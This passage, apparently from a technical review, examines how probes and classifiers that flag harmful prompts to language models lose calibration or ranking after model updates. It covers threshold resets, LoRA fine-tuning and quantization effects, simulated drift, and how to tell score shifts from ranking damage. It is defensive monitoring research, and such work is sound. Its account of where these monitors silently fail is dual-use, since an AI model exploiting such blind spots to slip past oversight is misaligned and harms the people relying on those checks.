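where p is the target FPR and r is the relative error that the operator will tolerate, at about 95% confidence. A 1% target needs 1,600 benign items for an error of at most half the target and 40,000 for an error of at most a tenth. With 1,000 items, r is 0.63, so the true FPR after one reset could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. The figures of 0.98 to 1.02 average over 1,000 splits, which cancels most of this error, but an operator gets only one split.

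### Why a reset does not calibrate the probabilities

Resetting the threshold changes which scores the system flags, but not how likely an item with a given score is to be harmful. If half of the items in the normal example are harmful, the probability that an item with score x is harmful is the sigmoid of 3x − 4.5, which is 0.5 at a score of 1.5. After the update adds 1 to every score, items with a 0.5 probability of being harmful score 2.5, and the old formula gives them a probability of 0.95. Moving the threshold to 3.33 restores the 1% FPR, but the formula still returns 0.95 for those items.

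Correcting the formula generally requires labelled harmful items as well, because the probability of harm depends on the base rate and on the score distributions of both harmful and benign items. The FPR depends only on benign scores, so a reset can work without examples of the latest kinds of harm. However, it can't provide the probabilities that Elkan's cost rule requires.

Berlin, who works on security software at Cisco, extends the reset to every threshold at once. At each release, his method converts the new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to an FPR of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. Other systems can then keep their thresholds when the model changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, the threshold for a 1% FPR flagged 1.02% of new benign transactions. Although the converted scores lie between 0 and 1, they are not probabilities that an item is harmful.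 A score of 0.5 means that one benign item in 1,000 scores at least that high.

### When an update damages the ranking

AUROC falls when a model update worsens the ranking of the scores, but not when it shifts the scores without changing their order. Some updates do worsen the ranking. Duan trained probes on two open-weight models, then updated the models in 12 ways while keeping the probes fixed. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, changed the AUROC very little. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, lowered it by a median of 0.037, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. Across all the updates, probes that detect harmful prompts lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in TPR at 1% FPR.

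*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) similarly reports that standard probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

It isn't clear why Shire and Kim found so much less damage to the ranking. The studies used different models, prompts and training data. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens, which may make a probe's ranking more stable. When Shire and Kim read the last position instead, the AUROC fell by 0.048 in one case, far more than in any of the 18 main results, though that test also changed the layer.

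A repair can restore the ranking without restoring the FPR. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the original ones. This repaired all 111 degraded probes he tested it on, as judged by AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a map in 27 cases, the 18 above and nine fine-tunes of their own. The AUROC stayed high, but the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other. This doesn't contradict Duan's result, because none of those probes had a damaged ranking to begin with. But an operator who realigns a probe still has to check the threshold.

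### Simulated drift that destroys the ranking

Sahoo and colleagues report a far more severe failure in their toxicity classifiers. They kept the classifiers fixed and altered the embeddings of the test comments to imitate a model update. The AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the misclassifications had a confidence above 0.8. An operator monitoring average confidence would have seen only a modest decline, even though the classifiers could no longer distinguish toxic comments from benign ones.

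Confidence stayed high because random noise moves many of a linear classifier's scores across the decision boundary without clustering them near it. The sigmoid then turns a score far from the boundary into a confident verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

The drift is much less realistic than the title's "catastrophic collapse" implies, because the team never updated a model. In the main experiment, they added separate random noise to each comment's embedding, whereas a real update applies one new model to every comment and can move similar comments in similar ways. They acknowledge that real updates may produce different kinds of drift.

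The noise was also much larger than they describe. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is therefore about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, which gives a rotation of about 31°. The classifier's failure is less surprising when noise moves every embedding that far in a random direction.

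They report a similar collapse when they added the same vector to every embedding. Their explanation, that noise overwhelms the signal, doesn't apply to a constant vector. Adding one shifts all of a linear classifier's scores equally, which can't change the AUROC, so only the later rescaling of each embedding to unit length could have reordered the comments.

The real updates are a better guide to the size of the risk than the simulation. In Duan's tests, about 14% of probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, so severe losses do happen, but most probes still ranked prompts usefully. The simulation does show that high confidence is not evidence of a good ranking.

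### Telling the two failures apart

A shift in a classifier's scores and a decline in how well they rank examples need different repairs. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares the two problems using constructed scores. Shifting all the scores equally reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% but didn't change the AUROC. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

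The data are artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to a real probe, but the difference should. If benign prompts now outscore harmful ones, no threshold can separate them, and the operator has to realign or retrain the probe. Duan's retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the updated models still represented the distinction but in a different direction.

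Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. If the points lie close to a rising line, the prompts' ranking has hardly changed and a new threshold is enough. A wide scatter means many prompts have changed rank, and checking whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones then requires labelled prompts.
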